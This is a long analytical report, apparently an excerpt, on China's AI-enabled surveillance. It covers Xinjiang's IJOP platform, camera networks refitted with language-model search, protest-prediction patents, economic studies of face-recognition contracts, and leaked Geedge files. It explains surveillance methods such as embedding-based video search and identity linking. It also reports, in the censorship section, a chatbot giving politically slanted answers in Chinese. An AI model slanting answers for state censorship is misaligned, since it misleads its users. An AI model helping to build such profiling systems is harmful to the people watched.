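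By contrast, James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents who authenticated the China Cables, told ICIJ that IJOP is a "machine-learning, artificial intelligence, command and control" platform that replaces human judgement. The bulletins partly support him, since they show that IJOP produced long lists of names and that officers acted on most of them. But they do not show how IJOP chose the names, and a simple rule can produce a long list. One bulletin ordered officials to screen almost 2 million users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, who could be identified without a sophisticated algorithm.

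Face recognition is the best-documented use of AI. The police app included software from the Chinese company Face++ to compare a person's face with the photo on their ID card. In one week in 2018, police in an Urumqi precinct of about 30,000 people scanned 935 faces, searched 2,057 phones, and recorded "No suspects". The anthropologist Darren Byler, who reviewed the files for The Intercept, thought the face scans showed significant use of AI and that IJOP was starting to direct police work in new ways. The evidence supports his view better than the idea that the system was wholly automated.

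IJOP also created a lot of work, because every alert required someone to visit, ask questions and fill in a form. An official told Human Rights Watch that staff could not finish the checks if they did them seriously. If the system had lost track of a villager, staff would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. The official said they did this out of conscience or tiredness.

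The official's account supports Anthropic's claim that rulers' need for people to carry out repression has limited it, since tired and reluctant staff made the system less effective. The account is not evidence that AI can remove that need, because IJOP relied on a large number of officials.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms if it searched a whole population for something rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's 25 million people, or 2,500 people, is planning an attack, and that a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the test is far more accurate than anything the Aksu list suggests.

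The test would correctly flag 2,475 attackers. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 24,997,500 people who are not attackers, or about 250,000. Only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an attacker. Catching every attacker would add only 25 correct flags. To make the numbers of correct and wrong flags roughly equal, the designers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

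Investigation can clear most of the innocent people flagged, but only if officers are free to clear them. Checking each name with a second, independent test of the same quality would leave about 2,450 attackers and 2,500 innocent people. Xinjiang's officials, however, had to rule out suspicion, which is very hard to do for someone flagged for having a sister abroad. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch also described arrest quotas, which led staff to pick up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours.

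A state that detains people on suspicion may tolerate wrong flags. Detainees have no lawyer or court through which to hold the authorities accountable for a mistake, while an official who misses an attacker, or merely seems disloyal, may be detained too. Wrong flags can also help the authorities. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness helps to spread fear, because people never know when they are "not OK". And if the aim is to indoctrinate a whole population, a devout person with no violent plans is an intended target.

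A Chinese intelligence service searching stolen American records for possible recruits would also get too many matches, and it would have fewer ways to check them. It could not send village officials to question 250,000 Americans, so it would need a much narrower search or more information about each person.

### Beijing's justification and the UN's assessment

Beijing says it is fighting the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and extremism. Riots in Urumqi in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several cities from 2013. The Chinese embassy in London responded to the China Cables by calling them fabrications and the camps vocational training centres. It said thousands of terrorist incidents had occurred between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since.

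Mass detention may have prevented some attacks, but a quiet period does not prove that it did, or that less brutal policing would have failed. Outsiders cannot easily check the record because the government controls information about violence in the region. In 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, a figure that is hard to interpret because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly. Even if the imaginary test had to find 13,000 real attackers, only about one in twenty of its flags would be correct.

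The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the abuses in Xinjiang "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Human Rights Watch cites this finding in its study of the phone searches, but makes the charge itself without the "may". It repeated the charge in August 2026, in *China* (2026), and called for a stronger international response to a decade of repression.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

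The app, bulletins and detainee list date from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show whether IJOP still uses the same rules or whether newer AI now does some of the work. By 2020 the authorities were also using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. CETC had built another IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, according to a January 2020 procurement document that put the price at nearly $43 million.

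More recent evidence comes mainly from purchasing records. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the American research group C4ADS, uses government and company records to trace surveillance suppliers in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The report finds the same surveillance architecture in all four, supplied through networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the number of records at more than 300,000. Such records are good evidence that the authorities are still buying equipment, and from whom, but much weaker evidence of whom the equipment flags or what happens to those people.

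That may become harder to find out, because a regional regulation on state secrets came into force in Xinjiang on 1 March 2026. Global Voices' *Human rights concerns abound over China's 'state secrets' regulation* (2026) describes it as effectively a local extension of the national secrecy law. It requires the lowest-level Party branches to appoint secrecy liaison officers and mandates the use of AI and big data to monitor flows of information, according to a summary by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC (2026)). Former officials who had access to classified information are barred from travelling abroad or speaking publicly. The Human Rights Foundation, another campaign group, reports in *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) that the travel ban can last for life. The rules would cover officials like the one who described the faked checks to Human Rights Watch.

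## The national camera network and its refit with language models

Police elsewhere in China buy much of the same equipment as police in Xinjiang, though they do not run checkpoints on the same scale. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, documents this using some 76,000 government purchasing notices from 2004 to May 2020. The authorities in Xinjiang watch whole ethnic and religious groups, while those elsewhere concentrate on newcomers from other parts of the country and on people they already consider a risk, such as former prisoners, drug users and petitioners.

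### From Skynet to Sharp Eyes

The national push for video surveillance began in 2003, when the Ministry of Public Security launched a programme called Safe Cities. According to ChinaFile, Skynet grew out of it two years later, promising round-the-clock coverage of major streets, schools and business districts. Both programmes were for cities. In 2015 nine Party and state bodies started Sharp Eyes to bring cameras to the countryside and connect rural systems with urban ones. Its name alludes to a Mao Zedong saying that praised people for spying on one another. Sharp Eyes aimed to cover all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020.

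Local officials decided for themselves what full coverage meant. In Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, they defined it as 100 cameras per square kilometre, or more than 33,000 cameras, and planned to buy enough to reach 30% of that. Chicago, which ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* gives as a comparison, had 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018.

Most of the new cameras were ordinary. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 in 2019, it listed only five for face recognition, with three at the bus station and two at a temple popular with tourists. But police can run face recognition software on footage from any camera with a sharp enough picture.

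The Chinese government publishes no complete count of surveillance cameras, and the outside estimates are weak. Most originate with IHS Markit, a market research firm that has tracked camera shipments since 2004, according to its *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report 2019* (2019). *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says*, in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration, gives the firm's later figures, and TechNode (2017) gives its earlier ones. The highest estimate comes from Comparitech, a consumer technology site.

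| Cameras in China | Year | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million (Skynet only) | 2017 | State media, quoted by Ryan and colleagues |
| 176 million | 2016 | IHS Markit estimate, in TechNode |
| 210 million | 2015 | Later IHS Markit estimate, in Security Sales & Integration |
| 349 million | 2018 | Same |
| 567 million | 2021 | Same, as a forecast |
| 626 million | 2020 | Earlier IHS Markit forecast, in TechNode |
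| 700 million | 2021 onward | Comparitech, citing IHS Markit |

These numbers are inconsistent. IHS Markit's later estimate for 2015 is higher than its earlier one for 2016, so the firm presumably changed its method. Comparitech assigns all 700 million cameras to Skynet, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 million that state media claimed in 2017. Comparitech calculated its figure of 15 million for Shanghai by multiplying the city's population by the national average of cameras per person.

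China had an estimated 349 million surveillance cameras in 2018, or one for every four people. This estimate is probably the best available, and it seems to include cameras in shops and offices. The United States had an estimated 70 million that year, or one for every 4.7 people. CBS News quotes Oliver Philippou, who wrote the report behind the estimate, as calling the two countries nearly level.

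The bigger difference is who controls the cameras. Most American cameras belong to private businesses, and the police usually ask for footage after a crime. In China the government pays for cameras in public places, and many local police forces have sought platforms that also collect video from hotels, petrol stations and schools.

### How the software matches a face

Face-recognition software first finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network, a program that developers train on examples, then converts the face into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. No single number represents a simple feature such as the length of the nose. During training, developers adjust the network until photographs of the same person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people do not.

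One common measure of similarity multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

If the software has scaled every vector to length 1, identical vectors score 1. In a simplified example with three numbers per vector, a passer-by has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the police hold photographs of two wanted men, with vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The passer-by scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 against the first man and 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 against the second. If the alarm threshold is 0.9, only the first comparison triggers an alarm.

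The police choose the alarm threshold. A lower threshold helps them catch more wanted people whose photographs are old or blurred, but it also leads them to stop more people by mistake. ChinaFile found that a Party committee in the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou bought a system in 2019 that could hold up to 999 watch lists, each with its own threshold. The committee could therefore accept many false alarms for a suspected terrorist and few for a petty thief.

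Large face-recognition networks need strict match thresholds to limit false alarms. Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, planned to buy 300 face-recognition cameras in 2019. If each camera captured 1,000 faces a day and the software compared each face with a list of 1,000 people, it would make 300 million comparisons a day. At one false match per million comparisons, the police would get 300 false alarms a day.

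The system can work. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that software in Hangzhou recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. But the newspaper had an incentive to pick a success, and one arrest doesn't show how often the alarms are wrong.

### From a match to a person's records

After a match, the police still have to link the person to other records. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) analyses a 2018 handbook, openly published by Tsinghua University, on how to build a system that does this. NetAskari is a newsletter whose writers used to work as journalists in China.

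In the handbook's design, software combines several of a person's identifiers into one hash, which identifies that person throughout the system. Even someone without a national identity number gets a hash. Searching for a single hash is much faster than comparing names, birth dates and phone numbers across databases. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one digit of the input changes, so a mistyped phone number could make the system treat one person as two. Much of the handbook is about storing, exchanging and cleaning data, and NetAskari says that many local officers lacked the training to enter it properly.

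Screenshots from an application used by police in Hunan province show that officers can use linked records to see a person's train journeys, flights and hotel check-ins, which hotels report in real time. They can also see call records, bank records and a diagram of who phones whom. The application warns of "high risk" people arriving in the area, and a summary screen counts the former convicts, drug addicts and members of ethnic minorities who live there. NetAskari concludes that an officer needs a login and internal permission, but no court order.

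This is better evidence than a sales brochure because a provincial police force had the application, but it does not show how complete the records were. NetAskari also reports that police sometimes found its writers surprisingly quickly on reporting trips to Xinjiang and other sensitive areas, and that plainclothes officers occasionally met them at the station. However, foreign reporters are an obvious priority, and the police may put much less effort into ordinary travellers.

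### The refit since 2024

By the early 2020s much of the network was wearing out. Many cameras dated from the mid-2010s and had been through years of humid summers, and the software was split across separate platforms. In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, issued a directive telling police forces to upgrade their equipment and use more advanced AI to move towards predictive policing. The directive followed a string of violent attacks, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. Pei told the Financial Times that the old system was "reactive" and poor at reading the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

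The best account of the refit is a newspaper report, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), which draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and on interviews with people in the industry. The main new feature is search by written description. With the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, an officer can type "a woman wearing a red hat" and get the matching clips. Before, the officer needed a picture of the person or had to watch the footage.

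The usual way to build such a search extends the method used for faces. Developers train a model on captioned pictures until a picture and its description produce similar vectors. The software then stores a vector for each scene, converts the officer's words into a vector, and returns the scenes whose vectors are closest to it. Police no longer need a photograph or watch-list entry to search for someone. They could search for everyone who carried a white sheet of paper on a certain evening, then use face recognition to identify them.

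The new systems also raise alerts for erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and people lingering by bridges, a possible sign of suicide risk. The notices that ChinaFile collected before mid-2020 already asked for cameras that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered or someone paced back and forth. Newer models may detect such behaviour more reliably, but the tenders are not evidence that they do.

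The new cameras do some of the analysis themselves, on chips from a Shanghai supplier, according to one of Olcott's sources. They can cost up to three times as much as old cameras, so some police forces keep their old ones and replace the servers between the cameras and the data centre with "AI PCs", which analyse the video locally and also cut cloud bills. A model small enough to run on these machines is far less advanced than a frontier model, and a Chinese lag of a few months behind American laboratories can make little difference to it.

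Spending on the refit is fairly small. Budgets in 12 tenders ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million ($1.5 million) per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan, or about $760 per camera, for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment at 300 billion yuan. If each of China's roughly 3,000 counties and districts spent 10 million yuan on the refit, the total would be 30 billion, a tenth as much. One person familiar with Hikvision's business expects investment to rise rapidly.

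Police are also connecting language models to their databases. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its "City Brain", which pools data from across the city. The same month, police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features. Hong Kong, which has its own police force, switched on face recognition across its SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The AI will also monitor crowds and read licence plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The police told the state-run Global Times that officers would review whatever the software flagged and that they would delete personal data within six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

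### Patents for predicting protest

Chinese officials call strikes, riots and demonstrations "mass incidents". In February 2026 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, described a group of patents for predicting them. In one of them, the Fujian Police Academy proposes an AI system that would use video, sound and official reports to warn police when an unusual crowd starts to form. If the system missed an incident, it would reanalyze the recordings to improve its detection.

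Other inventions score individuals, including a system that a law university in Chongqing has designed for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to correct a wrong by an official or someone else. The system would use cameras and microphones in government offices to detect strong emotion, and combine the results with facts about the person's life. Posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month counts as high risk, as does going a year without steady work or staying indoors for seven days. These fixed rules are much like those in Xinjiang's policing platform, and would flag many people who are only ill or unemployed.

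The patent applications show what Chinese institutions think the state wants, and that some would use an American model if necessary. Guizhou Normal University suggested OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" of its system for predicting incidents, and a Shenzhen company proposed using Meta's downloadable Llama to search social media for "negative sentiment". An application does not prove that a system was built or sold to any police force, and the China Media Project says that full deployment "remains an open question". Economists have used police contracts to try to measure the effect of face recognition on unrest, but patent applications can't support a similar estimate.

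### Censorship, minority languages, courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues also measured censorship by showing 200 images to four Chinese models and two American ones, and asking each model to describe the images and explain their context. Most of the images concerned 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Falun Gong religious movement, and the rest were controls. The researchers wrote the request in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times.

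They also ran two of the Chinese models on different companies' servers, which distinguishes filtering around a model from censorship within it. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the sensitive requests on Alibaba's own international service. On an American company's servers, it answered 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Most of the refusals therefore came from Alibaba's filter, but some came from the model itself and would also affect anyone who downloads it. The filter was crude and also blocked 15% of the requests in a control group made up mainly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

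Even when a model answers, the answer may be censored. Baidu's Ernie responded to nearly everything, but when the researchers showed it a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, its English response mentioned the group's persecution, while its response in simplified Chinese warned against "cults".

These tests measure what a chatbot will tell its users, not whether anyone is watching them. Moderation products can both control what a chatbot says and monitor its users. Tencent says its system gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, penalises repeat offenders and keeps detailed logs. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases.

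Commercial language models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because the market is too small to justify the cost. The state is paying for better ones. A laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, set up by the Ministry of Education in 2023, develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. It plans to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would detect sensitive text, pictures and video. The laboratory's website describes the platform as a research goal, so there may be no working version yet. The research also covers countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, where many people speak the same languages.

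The evidence from the courts is firmer. Since 2019, Shanghai has used the "206 System", built by iFlyTek, which combines files from police, prosecutors and courts and helps officials decide whether to arrest a suspect. Two academics with inside access to data from 2018 to 2021 found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy. A newer Shanghai system requires prosecutors to explain in writing any decision more lenient than the model recommends. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 defendants in 2024. The software did not create this bias against the defence, but it gives officials another reason to go along with it.

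State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou has a face-recognition roll call that flags prisoners who look angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. Fujian's prison administration says it uses DeepSeek to combine inmates' family backgrounds, communications and risk reports. There is good reason to doubt the emotion reading, since people's expressions don't always match their feelings. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing went further, promoting cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation".

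### A patchwork that depends on informants

The tenders, patents and brochures describe a more complete system than the police probably have. ChinaFile warns that officials do not always install what they buy or use it well, and its researchers could not report from inside China to check. They found no single database with all the country's surveillance records. Local governments buy their systems separately, so even a sophisticated tracking system may lose someone who crosses a county line. Holly Chik of the South China Morning Post said the findings showed a highly fragmented network.

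Some of the equipment may not be running. In recent years local governments have paid Hikvision late or not at all. In 2024 the company announced its withdrawal from five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge attributed the withdrawal to payment problems. No national figure exists for broken or idle cameras.

Even an incomplete system can be dangerous. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police went to the homes of people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the scene. ChinaFile's data also ends in 2020, and officials now hope AI will help link separate databases.

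*The Sentinel State* (Pei, 2023) argues that Chinese surveillance relies more on manpower than on technology. In China Leadership Monitor, Pei also used local yearbooks to estimate that ordinary informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. He called the estimate rough, and it excludes the specialised informants whom the police recruit. The radio station WBUR (2024) used a figure of 16 million.

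Informants do work that cameras cannot, such as confirming that a petitioner is at home before a Party congress or noticing that a neighbour has started holding prayer meetings. Local governments also employ "grid workers", who each watch a small area and report through a phone app. In 2016 the former mayor of Guangzhou said that one worker assigned 200 families could know every member of every household within six months.

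Pei's totals show how many people the state has enlisted but not how much they report, and lists of informants can be inflated, just as lists of cameras can. His argument still holds up well after the refit. Officers can now search video by description instead of watching it, and an executive told Olcott that police forces with the new servers, notably Hangzhou's, save a lot of time. But these searches don't replace home visits. Several of the patents depend on grid workers for their data, so their designers evidently expect to still need people.

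### Crime and public opinion

Chinese officials defend the network as a safety measure. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. It does not compare places with and without the technology. The refit can hardly explain much of a national fall, because it began only in 2024 and Olcott's sources say the first installations were mostly in dense city areas. Older cameras, changes in policing or changes in how many crimes people report may also have contributed.

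Comparitech found little correlation between cameras and crime in 150 cities worldwide. This is poor evidence about China, because the crime scores come from surveys of a website's visitors and every Chinese city is assigned the same national average for cameras. Olcott credits the existing networks with faster responses to fires and floods and with safer roads. This is plausible, and these benefits would not require facial recognition.

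The best available survey of public opinion is from 2019, when the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing asked people online about face recognition in public places. About two-thirds agreed that the technology had made public transport, campuses, shopping areas and housing compounds safer. But 80% worried about lax data security, and 57% about someone tracking their movements. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, and some people may hesitate to criticise the police in a survey.

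Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang, told ChinaFile that one reason people support the surveillance is that police target far fewer people outside the region. Those who are targeted know it, he said, while the others either do not notice the surveillance or feel safer because of it.

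## What studies of facial-recognition contracts found

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have used Chinese police contracts to study why police buy face recognition and whether it works. Their work is also the best evidence for the claim, often made alongside the race argument, that a state free to collect everything will build better AI.

Researchers used a Ministry of Finance database of nearly 3 million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They matched these with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition products, and found 28,023 contracts between such companies and the police or other security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

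### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, first asked whether police buy more face recognition after local unrest. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned each to a prefecture, the administrative level between province and county. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats.

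When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number typically varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the paper's summary figures, roughly 18 more events were followed by 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the effect faded within a few months.

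This could still be a coincidence, since a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and a richer police force. The economists therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had little to do with other local conditions. A thunderstorm, for example, can keep people at home while others protest elsewhere. A statistical program chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted where unrest would break out on days when it was also happening in other parts of China. Unrest predicted this way led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

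The method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A flood that destroyed cameras would violate this condition. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did not predict unrest well either, so the method depends heavily on the timing of unrest elsewhere.

After unrest, police also bought more high-resolution cameras. In the year after buying face recognition, they hired fewer officers and put a larger share of them in desk jobs. This counts somewhat against Pei's view that Chinese surveillance depends on manpower, although the hiring figures leave out informants and grid workers.

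### Purchases and later unrest

It is harder to tell whether the software works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. The economists asked instead whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it in places where the police already own more software. Leaving out the minor terms, their result is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × software

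Here "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "software" is the number of face-recognition contracts the police had signed by the previous quarter. Unrest, weather and software are all measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with average software, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. If the police have one standard deviation more software than average, the rise is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less.

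That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error in the basic version that runs from almost no reduction to about half. The reduction was larger, at more than half, where police had bought both software and new cameras. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

Face recognition bought by banks, schools and hospitals had no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the findings simply reflect well-run cities buying more technology and having fewer protests. A bigger worry is that a police force buying software may also be recruiting informants or detaining organisers, which the study doesn't measure.

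Relying on news reports to measure unrest is another weakness. If police with better surveillance also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall when it had not. Beraja and colleagues reply that they get similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how much they worry censors, and that their counts are close to those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. This is reasonable, but an event that no journalist heard about would be missing from all these sources.

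The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns broke out after police had bought all the software in the study, so the software evidently does not prevent all unrest.

### From police footage to commercial software

A company that works for the police may gain access to their data. It could use street video to train software that follows a person from one camera to the next, then adapt that software to track customers around a shop. But engineers busy with police work have less time for commercial products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to measure which effect is larger.

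The economists compared two groups of companies that had won police contracts. One group had its first police contract in a prefecture with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and the other had its first in a prefecture with fewer. Both groups were winners because police contracts bring money and connections as well as data, so comparing winners with other companies would do little to isolate the effect of data. The economists then counted the software products that each company registered with the government before and after the contract.

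Over three years, companies with police contracts in camera-rich prefectures released 1.9 more commercial products than those with contracts in camera-poor prefectures, a gain of 20% on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government, a gain of 52%, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. But companies in camera-poor prefectures also released about 5.8 more commercial products after their contracts. Access to more data therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the commercial growth in the camera-rich group, and the rest came with any police contract.

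The economists did not observe what footage each company received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. Companies in prefectures with more cameras were also older and had more capital, averaging $35 million compared with $20 million for the others, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The result also held when the economists adjusted for the companies' size and age, the value of the contract and the wealth of the prefecture, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai. Matilde Bombardini, an economist who discussed an earlier version at a conference, called it a "creative and important paper" in her slides, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2021).

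*AI-tocracy* offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Companies that won a police contract after a period of high unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, around half of them commercial. The gain was still about ten when compared with companies that won other government contracts in similarly troubled places. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the gain fell to four and could have been due to chance. They think adjusting for contract value overcorrects, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. When they used weather to predict the unrest, the gain of four was statistically significant.

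The number of products is a weak measure of their quality, since a modest product counts as much as a breakthrough. There is separate evidence that the best Chinese software was very good. At the time of *AI-tocracy*, Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government test of face-recognition accuracy.

### Who buys surveillance AI from China

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. The deals include sales to private buyers as well as governments. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Of the world's 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

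| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |

China supplied about 9% of the deals in mature democracies and 26% in the other countries. Its sales were split almost evenly between the two groups, but mature democracies are richer and buy more of everything. After adjusting for wealth and distance, and comparing with China's exports of other advanced technology, the economists found that weak democracies and autocracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese surveillance AI. American exports showed almost no such difference.

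Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year. The economists found no such pattern for American suppliers or for mature democracies buying from China.

The evidence that these purchases help autocrats stay in power is much weaker. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but countries that bought American ones saw a similar, though less certain, decline. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments tightening political control buy surveillance systems and weaken elections at the same time. Of the 21 countries that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. This difference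 is too small to support a strong conclusion.

American companies may not disclose sales to autocracies, which would distort the comparison between China and the United States as exporters, but leaving out American deals made little difference to the results for China. The economists know the price of only about 5% of deals, so a small trial and a national network usually count the same.

In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) called for careful regulation so that face recognition can spread without helping autocrats. They are concerned about how buyers use the technology. The deals do not show whether any footage goes back to China, which depends on who runs the servers and whether the supplier keeps remote access. So the export figures are evidence that Chinese surveillance technology is spreading, including to democracies, but not that Beijing is collecting Western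 data through it.

### Does collecting everything produce better AI?

*AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*, a 2019 Foreign Policy essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and James Waldo, calls it misleading and dangerous to believe that privacy rules hold the United States back while China feeds everything it collects into ever more powerful AI. The essay argues that no country came to dominate the world through nuclear weapons, even though governments did all the research in secret, and that no country would do so through AI, "no matter how much data different nations or companies scoop up". The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre where Schneier worked, quoted this passage.

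The nuclear comparison is an argument against one country dominating through AI, but it does not rule out a smaller advantage in particular products, which the contract studies found. Chinese companies led the world in face recognition, yet American companies still have the best language models in late 2026. The American lead does not prove that surveillance data is useless, because American export controls also limit China's supply of chips.

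Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argued that censorship and political control slow innovation by making it harder for scientists to exchange information and choose their own research. But surveillance produces large datasets that the state can pass to companies to improve their AI, which then improves the surveillance. They expected the United States to stay ahead if progress depended on new ideas, but thought China might overtake it if progress depended on large datasets.

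Language models need enormous datasets, mostly of text. They would learn almost nothing about grammar, law or computer code from millions of unlabelled faces. Models that also handle images can learn from pictures with informative captions, which street footage generally lacks. Surveillance video might help train a model that describes street scenes, and police reports might help train one that assists detectives, but neither would improve a general chatbot much. Commercial language models are still poor at Uyghur, even though Uyghurs are among the most closely watched people in the world.

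Other government records could matter more. Beraja and colleagues think their finding may apply wherever the state holds the best data, and mention health records and satellite images. But democracies have such records too. Beraja and colleagues cite a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon for AI medical services, which they say would require access to non-public patient data.

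The studies also cover only face recognition, and their contract data end in 2019, before the chatbot boom and the refit of China's cameras. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the growth in face recognition came at the expense of other kinds of AI. In an earlier version of the data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI might distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses.

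These findings bear on the claim by American lobbyists that privacy law would let China win the AI race. Strict limits on collecting face data might well lose American companies some sales of face-recognition software, but there is much less reason to think they would slow the development of language models, the race's current focus.

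## Exposed systems that track foreigners and Chinese abroad

Leaks and unsecured servers are better evidence than export figures of what sellers of surveillance technology do with the data and whom else they watch, because they contain the builders' own plans, software and sometimes records. Since August 2025, researchers have used such material to describe an internet-monitoring company, a police platform for foreigners, a university database on overseas Chinese, and a company that profiles politicians for propaganda campaigns.

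### Geedge Networks

Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor and monitor the internet. A large batch of its internal files appeared online in September 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the countries that have received Geedge's systems.

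This kind of equipment sits inside an internet provider's network, between users and everything they connect to. Data crosses the network in packets, each marked with the addresses of its sender and destination. Encryption hides a message's content, but the equipment can still record which service someone contacted, when, and how much data passed. The provider knows which subscriber was using each address and, for a mobile phone, roughly where the phone was. Geedge's design combines each citizen's traffic, locations and social connections in one profile.

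None of that requires advanced AI, but Geedge was researching uses for it. Benson and Goldstein followed this research through meeting minutes and progress reports. The teams were exploring whether large language models could make sense of the huge volume of intercepted records. They wanted to link people's movements to their online activity in real time and to build profiles of individuals deemed "harmful", including what they might do next and with whom.

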